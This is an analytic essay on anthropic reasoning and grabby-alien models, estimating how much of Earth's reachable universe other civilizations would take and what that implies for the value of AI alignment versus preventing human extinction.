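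SSA favours the view that we are alone, even though a crowded world fits the evidence best, because the balanced prior contains a great many worlds with almost no life. Each of these fits the evidence somewhat less well, but together they outweigh the crowded ones.

A total utilitarian using ADT would bet on a world like the second. That world has only about 150 expanding civilizations in the same volume, and roughly 90% of civilizations like ours start expanding. An expanding civilization from Earth would get 31% of the affectable universe, and no neighbour would be visible from here for another 20 billion years.

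### What SIA implies about our own future

SIA also affects what we should expect our own civilization to do. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, consider a universe in which civilizations reach our stage at some rate, a fraction f of them later expand, and all of those travel at the same speed. The proportion of space still empty today is e^(−k × rate × f × speed³), where k is a constant. The number of civilizations that see empty space around them, as we do, is the rate multiplied by that proportion, and SIA weights each possible universe by this number. Since the rate is uncertain over perhaps a hundred orders of magnitude, they treat each order of magnitude as equally likely and add up the weights. For given values of f and speed, the total is proportional to 1/(f × speed³).

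So SIA divides the prior probability of each value of f by f, and that of each speed by the cube of the speed, because if civilizations seldom expand, or expand slowly, many more like ours can appear before space fills up. If you think the highest practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light, then after applying SIA you should be 99.9% sure that it is 10%. The effect on f is milder. If you think the chance that civilizations like ours expand is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, you should become 90% confident in the lower figure. An argument that the Great Filter lies ahead of us starts from this result.

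A survey that was sure to detect every expanding civilization whose light has reached us, and found none, would return the estimate of speed exactly to its starting value. No survey can do the same for the estimate of f, which recovers only once humanity has begun to expand. Olson and Ord leave open how close existing astronomy comes to such a survey.

They also propose a test of SIA based on Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to a nearby star at 20% of the speed of light. If SIA is right, the project's engineers should run into unforeseen difficulties, and even their present goal may be close to the highest speed that any civilization could manage on very long voyages. If much faster travel starts to look practical, SIA becomes less credible, and so does the gloomy estimate of f. Success would be much stronger evidence than failure, because ambitious space projects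 often fail for ordinary reasons such as cost.

### Probability and decision weight

Even people who are sure that other civilisations exist need not base their decisions only on them. A universe with many civilisations may be more probable than one where we are alone and still have no more weight in our decisions, because our choice usually makes less difference there.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely to begin with, each with 100 units of space. In one, twenty civilizations like ours hold 5 units each, and in the other, a single civilization holds all 100. Any civilization that makes a certain choice, such as investing in alignment, improves each unit it holds by one point.

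| Approach | Weight of the crowded world | Weight of the solitary world |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only our own territory | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | ½ × 100 = 50 |
| SIA, counting only our own territory | 20/21 × 5 ≈ 4.8 | 1/21 × 100 ≈ 4.8 |
| ADT, counting everyone who chooses as we do | ½ × 20 × 5 = 50 | ½ × 1 × 100 = 50 |

Twenty civilizations with 5 units of space each control as much in total as one civilization with 100. If all twenty make the same choice, that choice affects as much space as the single civilization's would. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same balance in a different way: it multiplies the odds of the world with twenty civilizations, relative to the world with one, by twenty. Using SIA's probabilities and also adding up the effects of all twenty choices would count the civilizations twice.

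The balance depends on the others choosing as we do. If only four of the twenty reason as we do, the ADT weight of the crowded world drops from 50 to 10. A civilization that arose billions of years earlier, or that has already settled the questions we are asking, is probably not making the same choice as us.

The same cancellation applies to Olson and Ord's result about speed. A spacecraft at 10% of the speed of light can reach about 1/729 of the volume that one at 90% can, and SIA makes the slower limit 729 times as probable. A total utilitarian who is 99.9% sure that travel will be slow should therefore still give the two possibilities about equal weight when deciding what to do.

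The weight also falls surprisingly slowly as civilizations become rarer. Suppose there are five possible densities of civilizations, all equally plausible at first, and, for simplicity, that the civilizations that exist divide the space evenly.

| Average number of civilizations per 100 units | Probability under SIA | Units for each | Probability × units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
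| 10 | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 100 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.009% | 100 | 0.009 |

Someone who accepts SIA is 99% sure that our universe matches one of the first two rows, where civilizations crowd together. But more than a third of the weight lies in the other three, where they barely overlap or never meet. So even if we are nearly certain that aliens exist, much of our expected impact can come from worlds where they take little of what we could reach. Once there is less than one civilization per 100 units, the weight drops quickly, because a lone civilization cannot claim more than what is within its reach.

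Cook's two example worlds fit this pattern. The second has about a fiftieth as many expanding civilizations as the first, but Earth's share is about 310 times as large. If the same proportion of these civilizations are in our position in both worlds, the second gets six to seven times as much weight as the first, before considering how plausible each world was to begin with.

### The presumptuous philosopher

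The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. Under the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and under the second, a trillion times as many. The physicists plan an experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second a trillion times more likely. Suppose they run it anyway and the result supports the first theory, with only one chance in a million of error. According to SIA, the philosopher should still favour the second by a million to one. Most people find this absurd, and someone who favours common civilizations by ten billion to one, without having studied any planet but their own, seems to be making the same mistake.

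A defender of SIA can answer that ordinary evidence works this way. If astronomers chose a distant planet in advance and found a civilization there, everyone would agree that this strongly favoured the hypothesis that civilizations are common, by a factor of ten billion in the earlier example. SIA treats Earth like the chosen planet. Critics reply that nobody chose Earth in advance, and that we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where life had arisen, whichever planet that was. The dispute depends on whether "I exist" describes something that might not have happened. If it does, it is evidence like any other and SIA follows fairly naturally, but if some observer or other was bound to say it, it tells us very little.

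A second defence is that the alternatives are presumptuous too. Cook tried a prior that gave only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. SSA raised this to 55%, multiplying the odds by about 400, without any new evidence about red dwarfs. SSA also requires a choice of reference class, and it is unclear what would make one choice correct. For example, it would be strange to include everyone who lives before their civilization expands but exclude their descendants who live afterwards.

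Under ADT, the philosopher gives the two theories equal probability and agrees that the experiment is worth running. But if she is offered a bet on the second theory and cares about everyone's total winnings, she should accept terrible odds, because a trillion times as many people win if the theory is true. She would bet like a believer in SIA without being confident that the second theory is true. This is an improvement for people who object to her confidence. People who also object to the bet can avoid it by caring about average rather than total winnings, so that the number of winners does not matter.

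None of these replies settles the question, and remaining unsure is reasonable. Someone evenly split between SIA and SSA who accepted Cook's balanced prior would put the chance that we are alone at about 43%, though hardly anyone who applied just one of the rules would give that answer.

### Infinite worlds

This counting fails if the universe is infinite. Space appears to be flat or nearly so, which means the universe is either extremely large or infinite. An infinite universe contains infinitely many civilizations whether they arise once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰. Neither hypothesis puts more people in our situation than the other, so SIA can't be used to compare them.

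Cook avoids this by counting civilizations per unit of volume in a very large but finite region, which restores the factor of ten billion. This natural approach gives the same answer for any large enough region, as long as the universe looks much the same everywhere. But it adds an assumption to SIA, which originally concerned the number of observers rather than their density. In an infinite universe, every civilization in the common world could be paired with one in the rare world, with none left over, so neither world would have more.

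Infinity causes a separate problem for total utilitarians. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, nothing we do can increase the total, even filling another billion galaxies with such lives. Philosophers call this infinitarian paralysis. Cook prefers a decision-theoretic approach such as ADT, and he finds total utilitarianism more appealing than average utilitarianism if the world is finite. But he thinks the world is probably infinite, and that some of the ways to avoid paralysis are closer to the average view. He adds that the chance to trade with other civilizations might lead even average utilitarians to bet that they exist. Without that trade, switching from the total view to the average view raises the weight on our being alone from 0.2% to 89%, with the same balanced prior and astronomical assumptions.

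## How much of the reachable universe would other civilizations take?

How much other civilizations matter depends on S, the share of the reachable universe that Earth would claim first, and q, the fraction of that share that others would take if Earth didn't. Astronomers can't measure either, so researchers assume how often expanding civilizations appear and how fast they travel, then model their spread and calculate what is left when probes from Earth arrive. When there are other civilizations, average estimates of S range from well under 1% to about 5%, and those of q from about half to nearly all. For people who don't treat our own existence as evidence of how common civilizations are, q can fall almost to zero.

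### Did we arrive just before a deadline?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that humanity has appeared surprisingly early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and the smallest last for trillions of years. Hard steps, which are steps toward advanced life that most planets run out of time to complete, make our early appearance more surprising because they favour longer-lived planets. If there are six hard steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life.

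They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. Hard steps that all succeed in time tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one was, so e steps divide Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years into e + 1 similar intervals. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 4. They use 6 as a cautious middle value. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for longer than 50 billion years.

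"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humans appeared early because civilizations like ours can arise only before others fill the universe. These "grabby" civilizations expand at a common speed, keep the space they take, visibly change it, and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there. If they will soon hold all the space, anyone who finds empty space around them must have arrived early, and the trillions of years still to come would never produce people in our position.

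Robin Hanson and his colleagues' model of grabby civilizations, which expand and visibly transform the space they occupy, has three adjustable numbers. The first reflects how many hard steps life must pass through to produce such a civilization. The second is how often these civilizations appear, which the researchers estimate by treating today as a typical date for one to begin. They argue that this works even if humanity never expands, because we can still estimate when it could have begun. The third is how fast the civilizations expand. We see no transformed regions in the sky, although slow expanders would already have created some that look larger than the full Moon. Fast expanders would reach us soon after their light did, so we would be unlikely to have seen them yet. The researchers therefore conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

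With these numbers, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. By Ord's cube rule, a civilization travelling at half the speed of light can reach about 2.5 billion galaxies, so its share S would be about 1% at most.

In this model the replacement fraction is 1, because civilizations eventually take everything. This result depends partly on the simulated universe expanding ever more slowly, which lets civilizations eventually reach every gap between them. The real expansion is accelerating, which could put some galaxies permanently out of reach. But if the neighbours are only a billion years away, they would reach most of the gaps long before expansion made that impossible.

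Delay also loses us more territory if we have neighbours than it would in an empty universe. Suppose they travel at the same speed as we do and we would meet them in 500 million years. If we left 10 million years late, the border would be 1% closer to home and we would lose about 3% of our territory. Delaying a century to make AI safer would lose us about three ten-millionths of it.

In his short essay *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that if aliens will fill the universe anyway, our choices now affect only what our descendants experience before they meet the aliens and how much they influence the mix of cultures afterwards. He puts the time before that meeting at about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. He expects the universe to be full of creatures who find life worth living whatever we do, so he thinks humanity should try to become a civilization that others would want to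 imitate. Many people believe that all future value depends on choices made now, but Hanson concludes that only part of it does, though that part is astronomically large.

This way of counting differs from S. If borders hold after contact, our descendants could keep their galaxies for as long as small stars burn, thousands of times longer than the billion years Hanson counts, so his first item greatly understates what they would have. If cultures blend, or strong ones force others to copy them, territory is a poor guide to the long run and his second item matters most.

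### The planets that sent nobody

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden reached a less extreme result from the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the fact that we see no other civilizations. His argument doesn't rely on hard steps or on how early humanity appeared.

He first estimated how many planets could have sent probes here. He assumed that a civilization takes between 2 and 8 billion years to arise on a planet, most often about 4.5 billion, as ours did. He also assumed that its probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and stop every 300 million years to regain the speed they have lost to cosmic expansion. For each past date, he multiplied the density of planets that could have produced a civilization then by the volume of space from which its probes could have reached the Milky Way by now. The total over all dates is about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets.

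As far as we can tell, no civilization from another planet has reached us. Let f be the chance that a planet produces a civilization that travels between galaxies, and N the number of planets from which such a civilization could have reached us by now. The chance that none came is (1 − f)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−N × f). If f were 10⁻¹⁵, we would expect about 17 civilizations to have reached us, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 100 million. If f were 10⁻¹⁷, the chance of seeing none would be 84%. The absence of visitors therefore rules out high values of f but hardly helps us distinguish between low ones.

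SIA has the opposite effect, because it multiplies the probability of each value of f by the number of civilizations like ours that the value implies. Finnveden's starting assumptions about life are so uncertain that every order of magnitude of f in the relevant range is about equally likely at first. The final weight on each is then roughly proportional to f × e^(−N × f), which is greatest when N × f, the number of civilizations we would expect to have reached us by now, is 1. His median for f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, which implies about 0.7 expected arrivals.

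The result barely depends on his starting guess. He deliberately chose a pessimistic one, that life arises about once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with an uncertainty of 50 orders of magnitude. Starting from once per planet instead moves the median only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) finds the same peak with a much simpler model. It uses three numbers: how often galaxies launch self-spreading machines, how fast the machines travel, and the earliest date at which anyone could launch them. He finds that under SIA, the most favoured universe is 63% full today. The empty fraction is e⁻¹, or 37%, as in Finnveden's calculation when the expected number of arrivals is 1.

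To estimate from this rate how much space other civilizations would take, Finnveden scattered about 100,000 points through a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, each point representing about 4 million galaxies. He simulated civilizations appearing at random and spreading from the Big Bang to 60 billion years after it, leaving out any that would already have reached Earth. Then he compared when other civilizations first reached each point with when probes from Earth would.

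At the median value of f, Earth arrives first at 0.5% of the space it can reach, and without us other civilizations would eventually take almost all of that. Averaged over all values of f, Earth arrives first at 5% of reachable space. Without us, other civilizations would eventually take 64% of that share, or about 3.2% of reachable space, and the remaining 1.8% would stay empty forever.

The average is ten times the median because Earth gets an enormous territory in a few sparsely populated worlds. About 7% of the probability falls on values of f below a tenth of the median. In an invented example with 100 worlds, Earth's share is 1% in 93 of them, and other civilizations would take all of it if Earth did not. In the other 7, Earth's share is 60%, and other civilizations would take 55% of that. The typical share is 1%, but the average is about 5%. Across all 100 worlds, other civilizations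 would take only 63% of the space Earth could have had, even though they would take all of it in 93 of them.

The median is the better guide to what will probably happen, but multiplying territory by value requires the 5% average and the 64% that goes with it. Combining the 0.5% with the 64% mixes two different calculations.

Finnveden also varied his assumptions:

| Assumption | Part of Earth's share that others would take |
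|---|---|
| Main version | 64% |
| Probes never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Probes travel at half light speed, and expansion is visible from afar | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to arise | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to arise | 73% |
| Planets form as early as stars do, and civilizations arise quickly | 49% |
| Planets form 2 billion years later than in the main version, and civilizations arise slowly | 81% |

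The estimates range from roughly 50% to 80%, mostly depending on when civilizations could have started appearing. If they could have appeared long ago, they must be rare, since none has reached us, but if they are only now becoming common, many could be on their way. SIA also favours the later dates. Finnveden gives the version in the last row about 7.5 times as much weight as his main version, before considering the astronomical evidence for either. In a discussion of his results, he was willing to defend only a wider range, from 30% to 95%.

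Probe speed has surprisingly little effect on Earth's share of the reachable universe, as long as probes can keep regaining the speed they lose. If they travel ten times as fast, a thousand times as many planets could have sent someone here, so the silence implies that expanding civilizations are a thousand times rarer. But each one also covers a thousand times as much space, so Earth's share stays the same, while the number of galaxies in that share grows a thousandfold.

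### From 64% to 84%

In 2025, Maxime Riché combined Finnveden's results with those of Cook's simulation to estimate how much of Earth's share of space other civilizations would take in our absence. His conservative estimate is Finnveden's 64%. His best guess is 84%. He measured the area under a curve in one of Cook's published graphs by counting pixels, and found that about 16% of the space would go unused without us. When he judged the same graph by eye, he got 82% instead of 84%.

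The curve he measured weights possible worlds as a total utilitarian would under anthropic decision theory (ADT). The matching curve for SIA gives about 90%, but it averages over worlds by probability alone. The 84% gives more weight to worlds where Earth's territory is larger, so it is the figure to compare with Finnveden's 64%. Part of the gap between 84% and 64% probably comes from Cook's long-lived planets. In some of his worlds new civilizations can keep appearing for trillions of years, whereas in Finnveden's model a planet produces one within 8 billion years or not at all.

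These figures can fall close to zero for someone who counts only the direct effects of their own choice and rejects SIA. Such a person should weight each world by its prior probability and by the territory Earth would get there, which greatly favours worlds where we are alone and nobody could replace us. Finnveden's prior makes life so rare that Riché puts q at no more than about 1%. On Cook's prior, which makes life less rare, the limit is about 50%.

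Riché presents this as a dispute between causal decision theory, which counts only the effects you cause, and evidential decision theory, which also counts the fact that people exactly like you will choose as you do. This leaves out causal decision theorists who accept SIA. They already think crowded worlds are far more probable, so they expect the same 5% and 64% for our own Earth without counting any copies. Only someone who rejects both SIA and evidential decision theory gets the low figures.

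He also suggests that people unsure which of the two theories is right should act on the higher estimates, because the effects of astronomically many copies would far outweigh those of one person. He admits that this argument isn't fully rigorous. It would let even a very small credence in evidential decision theory settle the question, which seems a good reason not to rely on it.

Riché's figures also assume that space keeps its value until another civilization arrives. He roughly estimates that others might reach the space we would have taken 0 to 40 billion years after we would have. Stars like the Sun burn out in about 10 billion years, somewhat smaller ones in about 100 billion, and red dwarfs much later. He gives a 50% chance that the most useful resource will be something that hardly decays, such as dark matter or loose hydrogen. Given this, he guesses an average loss of 6%, which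 would lower his 84% to 79%. That adjustment is much smaller than the uncertainty about which resources an advanced civilization could use.

### Criticism of the grabby model

Critics have disputed both the hard steps and the claim that aliens are needed to explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may have been no hard steps. For long periods, Earth's surface may have been unfit for complex cells, for animals or for humans. Each could have evolved fairly readily once geological change produced the right conditions, and our late arrival in Earth's history would then reflect the slow pace of that change. The researchers present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

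If they are right, a planet around a long-lived star might gain little from its extra trillions of years, since a civilization would usually appear once conditions allowed it, or never. Our early date would then be much less surprising, and there would be less need for the deadline to explain it. Kipping thinks this criticism has reduced the grabby model's impact, and he left hard steps out of his own model partly for that reason.

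*Solar Hegemony* (Kipping, 2025) offers a rival explanation, that small stars never have observers. This would make two odd facts unsurprising: we live in the first 0.1% of the era in which stars shine, and we orbit a Sun-like star although about three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs. Kipping calculates that this hypothesis explains the two facts about 1,600 times better than luck does.

He also tested a crude version of the grabby hypothesis, in which no new observers appear anywhere after some cut-off date. By his figures, it does about 70 times worse than the hypothesis that red dwarfs are barren, because a cut-off can explain why we are early but not why we don't orbit a red dwarf.

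The test isn't entirely fair to the grabby model. The data only place Kipping's cut-off somewhere in the first 310 billion years of the universe, while Hanson and colleagues expect a deadline within a few billion years of now, which would better explain why we appeared when we did. Both explanations could be true at once. Hanson and colleagues also question whether small stars are barren. Red dwarfs may scorch their planets with flares or leave one side permanently dark, but this rules out advanced life only if it must develop much as it did on Earth. Planets covered by oceans, for instance, might escape most of these problems.

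Kipping acknowledges that a strong enough initial preference for universes with many observers could outweigh his result. He regards such a preference as dogmatic because hardly any observation could change it. A supporter of SIA would answer that the preference follows from a general rule adopted before making any astronomical observations.

These objections weaken one reason for expecting neighbours, but they do not show that we have none. They barely affect Finnveden's estimate, which relies on SIA and the fact that we see no other civilizations. However, someone who rejects SIA and accepts Kipping's argument about red dwarfs has little reason left to think that S is small.

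Another objection is that the universe would be partly full today only if the launch rate fell within a fairly narrow range, out of the dozens of orders of magnitude that seem possible. Kipping calculates that machines travelling at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. For machines close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would take the universe from half full to 99.9% full. SIA favours that narrow range because it contains the most civilizations like ours. Without SIA or the puzzle about our date, there is no particular reason to expect a rate within it.

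*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a mostly full universe with an empty region around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. This seems a minor difficulty, because the civilizations and gaps in the grabby model are spread evenly on a large enough scale, and we could only have evolved in a gap. An advantage of the idea is that astronomers can look for the filled regions far away.

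We may not see other civilizations even if they exist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if machines expand without visibly changing the places they occupy, the lack of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence that nobody is coming. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case their argument for very fast expansion fails. Finnveden's main analysis doesn't depend on visibility, because it uses only the fact that nobody has arrived here.

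### Keeping the space, and getting there at all

S and q are both calculated on the assumption that whoever arrives first keeps the space. Hanson and colleagues need this assumption to predict how many galaxies each civilization ends up with, but not to predict when civilizations meet. In Finnveden's average, Earth claims 5% of the reachable universe. Others would eventually arrive in 64% of that territory, and Earth's probes could travel on into the other 95% after others had claimed it. If civilizations fight, trade or share, Earth could end up with much more or much less than 5%. Sandberg has suggested that future technology may let a civilization destroy its resources before an attacker can seize them, which would remove the main reason to attack. First arrival would then be a reasonable guide to who keeps what, but nobody knows whether such a defence would work.

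All the estimates also assume that civilizations can travel between galaxies. If they can't, our not having seen any puts a much weaker limit on how common they are, and a civilization from Earth could reach only our galaxy and its near neighbours, or even only our planetary system. Finnveden excludes such worlds, arguing that people in them could hardly affect the distant future. But he notes that a vast number of civilizations confined to their own planetary systems might together control about as much of the universe as a few that spread everywhere. For someone who counts the effects of all their copies' choices, these worlds could therefore matter roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

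Including worlds where civilizations can't leave their own stars would lower q, because those civilizations can't take anyone else's place. Someone who gave these worlds a fifth of the decision weight and accepted Finnveden's 64% for the rest would put the replacement fraction at about 51%.

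## Do other civilizations lower the stakes of alignment, or only of survival?

Other civilizations lower the stakes of both, but of survival much more. Suppose, using the averages from Lukas Finnveden's simulation, that Earth would claim 5 of the 100 units of space in the reachable universe (S = 5), and that others would eventually take 64% of those 5 if nothing from Earth expanded (q = 0.64). Suppose also that aliens would produce as much value per unit of space as people and aligned AI from Earth (a = v = 1), and that a misaligned AI would produce none (u = 0). Aligning an AI that would otherwise have taken the space then gains S(v − u) = 5 units of value. Preventing extinction gains S(v − qa) = 5 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.8 units if an aligned expansion follows.

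In an empty universe, each of these gains is 100 units. Neighbours therefore cut the value of alignment 20-fold and the value of preventing extinction about 55-fold, which leaves alignment worth nearly three times as much.

Finnveden did the same accounting in 2019. He wrote the expected value of the future as sp(v − qa). Here s is the volume of space that Earth would get, p is the chance that life from Earth survives long enough to get it, v is the value of each unit of space it settles, q is the share of that space that aliens would otherwise settle, and a is the value of each unit they settle. Raising v by one unit adds sp, which doesn't depend on aliens. Raising p adds s(v − qa) per unit, which shrinks as aliens become more numerous or better. He counted alignment among the ways to raise v, since an unaligned AI would probably settle space too. In a later comment he estimated that alignment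 matters about three times as much as survival, for someone who thinks aliens are as good as humans and a misaligned AI's universe is no better than an empty one.

He doubted that the 20-fold loss of territory would change anyone's priorities, because estimates of the size of the long-term future already differ by tens of orders of magnitude. That seems right for most people who accept this way of counting, but not for someone who thought alignment was only ten times as valuable as relieving poverty. A total utilitarian who counts the choices of all our copies may not see a loss, because the copies' many small territories can add up to as much space as one large one.

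The ratio between alignment and survival doesn't depend on S at all, only on q and on how good the aliens are. With S fixed at 5, preventing extinction gains:

| Replacement fraction | Aliens worth nothing (a = 0) | Half as good as us (a = 0.5) | As good as us (a = 1) | As bad as we are good (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0.64 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| q = 0.84 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

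Alignment is worth 5 in every case. That is more than six times the value of survival if alien civilizations are as good as we are and, as Maxime Riché estimates, would recover 84% of the resources we would otherwise have used. Alignment and survival are worth the same if alien civilizations have no value, and survival is worth more if they do harm.

Neighbours also make a worthless AI takeover worse than extinction, when the two would otherwise be equally bad. If humanity dies out and leaves nothing behind, aliens eventually make good use of 3.2 of the 5 units. A misaligned AI that expands takes those 3.2 units from them. Its expansion is better than our extinction only if it produces more than 64% as much value per unit of space as we would.

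### Surviving long enough to fail

The figure of 1.8 units assumes that the survivors align their AI. Let c be the chance that they do. If a misaligned AI produces nothing, preventing extinction gains S(cv − qa). With c at one half and the other numbers unchanged, that is 5 × (0.5 − 0.64), or −0.7 units. Saving humanity would then be a mistake, because it would replace aliens who are certain to use the space well with a civilization that has only an even chance of doing so.

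That result should make us doubt that a = 1. Aliens would presumably have to get through the invention of AI too, and there is no obvious reason to assume they always succeed if we have only an even chance. If they succeed as often as we do, a is 0.5 and preventing extinction gains 5 × (0.5 − 0.32), or 0.9 units. Alignment is then worth more than five times as much as survival, compared with twice as much in an empty universe.

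So if we have neighbours, whether our survival is worthwhile depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. In an empty universe, any chance of success makes survival worthwhile, as long as failure is no worse than leaving the universe empty. If others would take our place, the chance of success has to exceed qa, with v set at 1.

### Is humanity's future replaceable?

Maxwell Tabarrok took the idea much further in a 2022 essay. He imagines a student who points a telescope at a planet of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and sees lights on its night side. Two civilizations so close together would suggest billions in the galaxy. Tabarrok argues that anyone who values alien lives and cares about the far future as much as the present should then conclude that humanity's future hardly affects the total value.

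Tabarrok applies this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future. Tabarrok replies that if aliens will supply that future anyway, only the number of people killed matters. The difference between peace and the first war is then greater, because the first war kills 99% of people and the second kills only 1% more.

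This goes too far, because aliens would have to replace almost everything we lost. Even if Earth's successors never left the solar system, they could keep a population of ten billion, the number per star that Bostrom assumed for biological people, for five billion years. With lifetimes of a century, that makes 5 × 10¹⁷ lives, roughly sixty million times the number of people alive today. Parfit's ordering therefore holds unless aliens would make up for all but about one part in sixty million of that loss.

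Tabarrok also concludes that replaceable civilizations should take more risks. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule recommends maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome, which makes sense if extinction would waste everything. If other civilizations would replace us, Tabarrok would maximize expected value instead. He thinks AI and biotechnology, which might destroy us or bring enormous benefits, look much better by that standard.

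For biotechnology the reasoning works. Suppose a new technology has a 50% chance of doubling the value of our future and a 50% chance of ending it. With 5 units of space, refusing the gamble leaves us with 5. If failure means a pandemic that kills everyone, aliens as good as us recover 3.2 units, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.2, or 6.6. In an empty universe it would only have broken even. But if failure means a misaligned AI that expands, nobody recovers anything, and the gamble is worth 5, the same as refusing it. Neighbours give us no reason to be bolder with AI of that kind. (The sums leave out the eight billion people who would die in either disaster, which most of us would count as a strong reason to refuse.)

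### Would aliens do as well as we would?

Nobody has data on *a*, the value of alien futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, start from the values we would hold after long reflection. Those values probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. They conclude that we should prefer our own descendants to settle space, even if we expect them to do it badly.

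Their argument can make pessimists less opposed to human survival. They describe Ana, who expects human settlement of space to be bad on balance, and Chris, who expects it to be good. Suppose Ana values our future at −1 per unit of space and the aliens' at −1.5, while Chris values ours at 1 and theirs at 0.5. With q at 0.64, survival is worth −1 + 0.96, or −0.04 per unit, to Ana, and 1 − 0.32, or 0.68, to Chris. Taking aliens into account moves Ana from firm opposition to near indifference and lowers the value Chris places on survival by about a third. Someone evenly torn between the two views would be neutral about survival in an empty universe but now favours it, at 0.32 per unit.

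A pessimist should reverse position only if the aliens would be about 1.6 times as bad as we would (1 divided by 0.64). Finnveden puts the threshold at 1.4, which fits the rounder 70% he sometimes uses for q.

How much worse aliens would be depends partly on what morality is. If there are moral truths that any intelligent species could discover, as it discovers mathematics, aliens may reach them as often as we do. If values are products of a species' history, other humans are more likely than aliens to share yours. We don't need to settle this to judge whether alignment is worth more than preventing extinction. Someone who gives an 80% chance to aliens being as good as us, and a 20% chance to their being worthless, should set *a* at 0.8. That raises the value of preventing extinction from 1.8 units to about 2.4, which is still only half the value of alignment.

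Evidence from Earth on whether humans are unusually compassionate is mixed. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects several earlier attempts to weigh it. Brian Tomasik observes that humans are unusually compassionate among Earth's animals. Bonobos might have done better in our place, but chimpanzees or killer whales would probably have done worse. Against this, Anthony DiGiovanni lists factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries and humans' greater planned aggression compared with other primates. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species would have to be fairly cooperative to settle space. Tomasik answered that it could also suppress its internal conflicts through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that doesn't extend beyond the group.

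Minds like ours could also make outcomes worse. Tomasik points out that computations modelled on humans might contain more of what we recognize as suffering. DiGiovanni similarly argues that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less of what we consider good, but also less of what we consider bad.

### Riché's case for similarity

Riché thinks that such considerations roughly cancel out. He guesses that other expanding civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of space as ours. One reason is that nobody can predict how human ancestry would affect a civilization billions of years later. If our descendants seem as likely to do 20% better than aliens as 20% worse, we should expect them to do equally well. His other reason is that the few species that reach the stars may have had to pass through similar stages and acquire similar traits.

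Despite this uncertainty, we know that some humans hold our values, and we don't know that about any other civilization. That is a reason to put a somewhat below v, and the guess of 95% to 99% makes very little allowance for it.

The idea was opened to public challenge in March 2025, when the Effective Altruism Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether extra effort should go into reducing the chance of extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. For *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) invited several philosophers and researchers to answer questions in writing, and Riché asked for the best arguments against his hypotheses.

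Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found it plausible that other civilizations would take most of the space if any exist within reach, but implausible that they would do about as much good with it as we would. He argued that he has some influence over what humans do with the future and none over what aliens do, and that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns how good each civilization's future is on average, not how much we can change it. Both can be right, because a large gap between the best and middling futures is a reason to work on alignment even if aliens do as well as we do on average.

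MacAskill raised a deeper objection. He was sympathetic to treating our civilization as typical, but asked how that fits with the belief that our actions matter. If work done now could raise or lower the value of Earth's future, it is unclear which of the possible values we should assign to alien civilizations, and picking the middle one looks arbitrary. Riché answered that this is a minor problem as long as our influence is small, say less than 1%, but that it could become serious for the people who choose the values of the first superintelligent AI.

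One way out is to average the value of alien futures over civilizations that work seriously on alignment and those that don't. Suppose this work raises a civilization's chance of success from 40% to 60%, and half of all civilizations do it. An alien future is then worth 0.5 on average. With q at 0.84, preventing the extinction of a careful civilization gains 5 × (0.6 − 0.84 × 0.5), or 0.9 units, while preventing the extinction of a careless one loses 0.1. We could be typical to begin with and still learn, from watching our own laboratories and governments, whether we are careful or careless.

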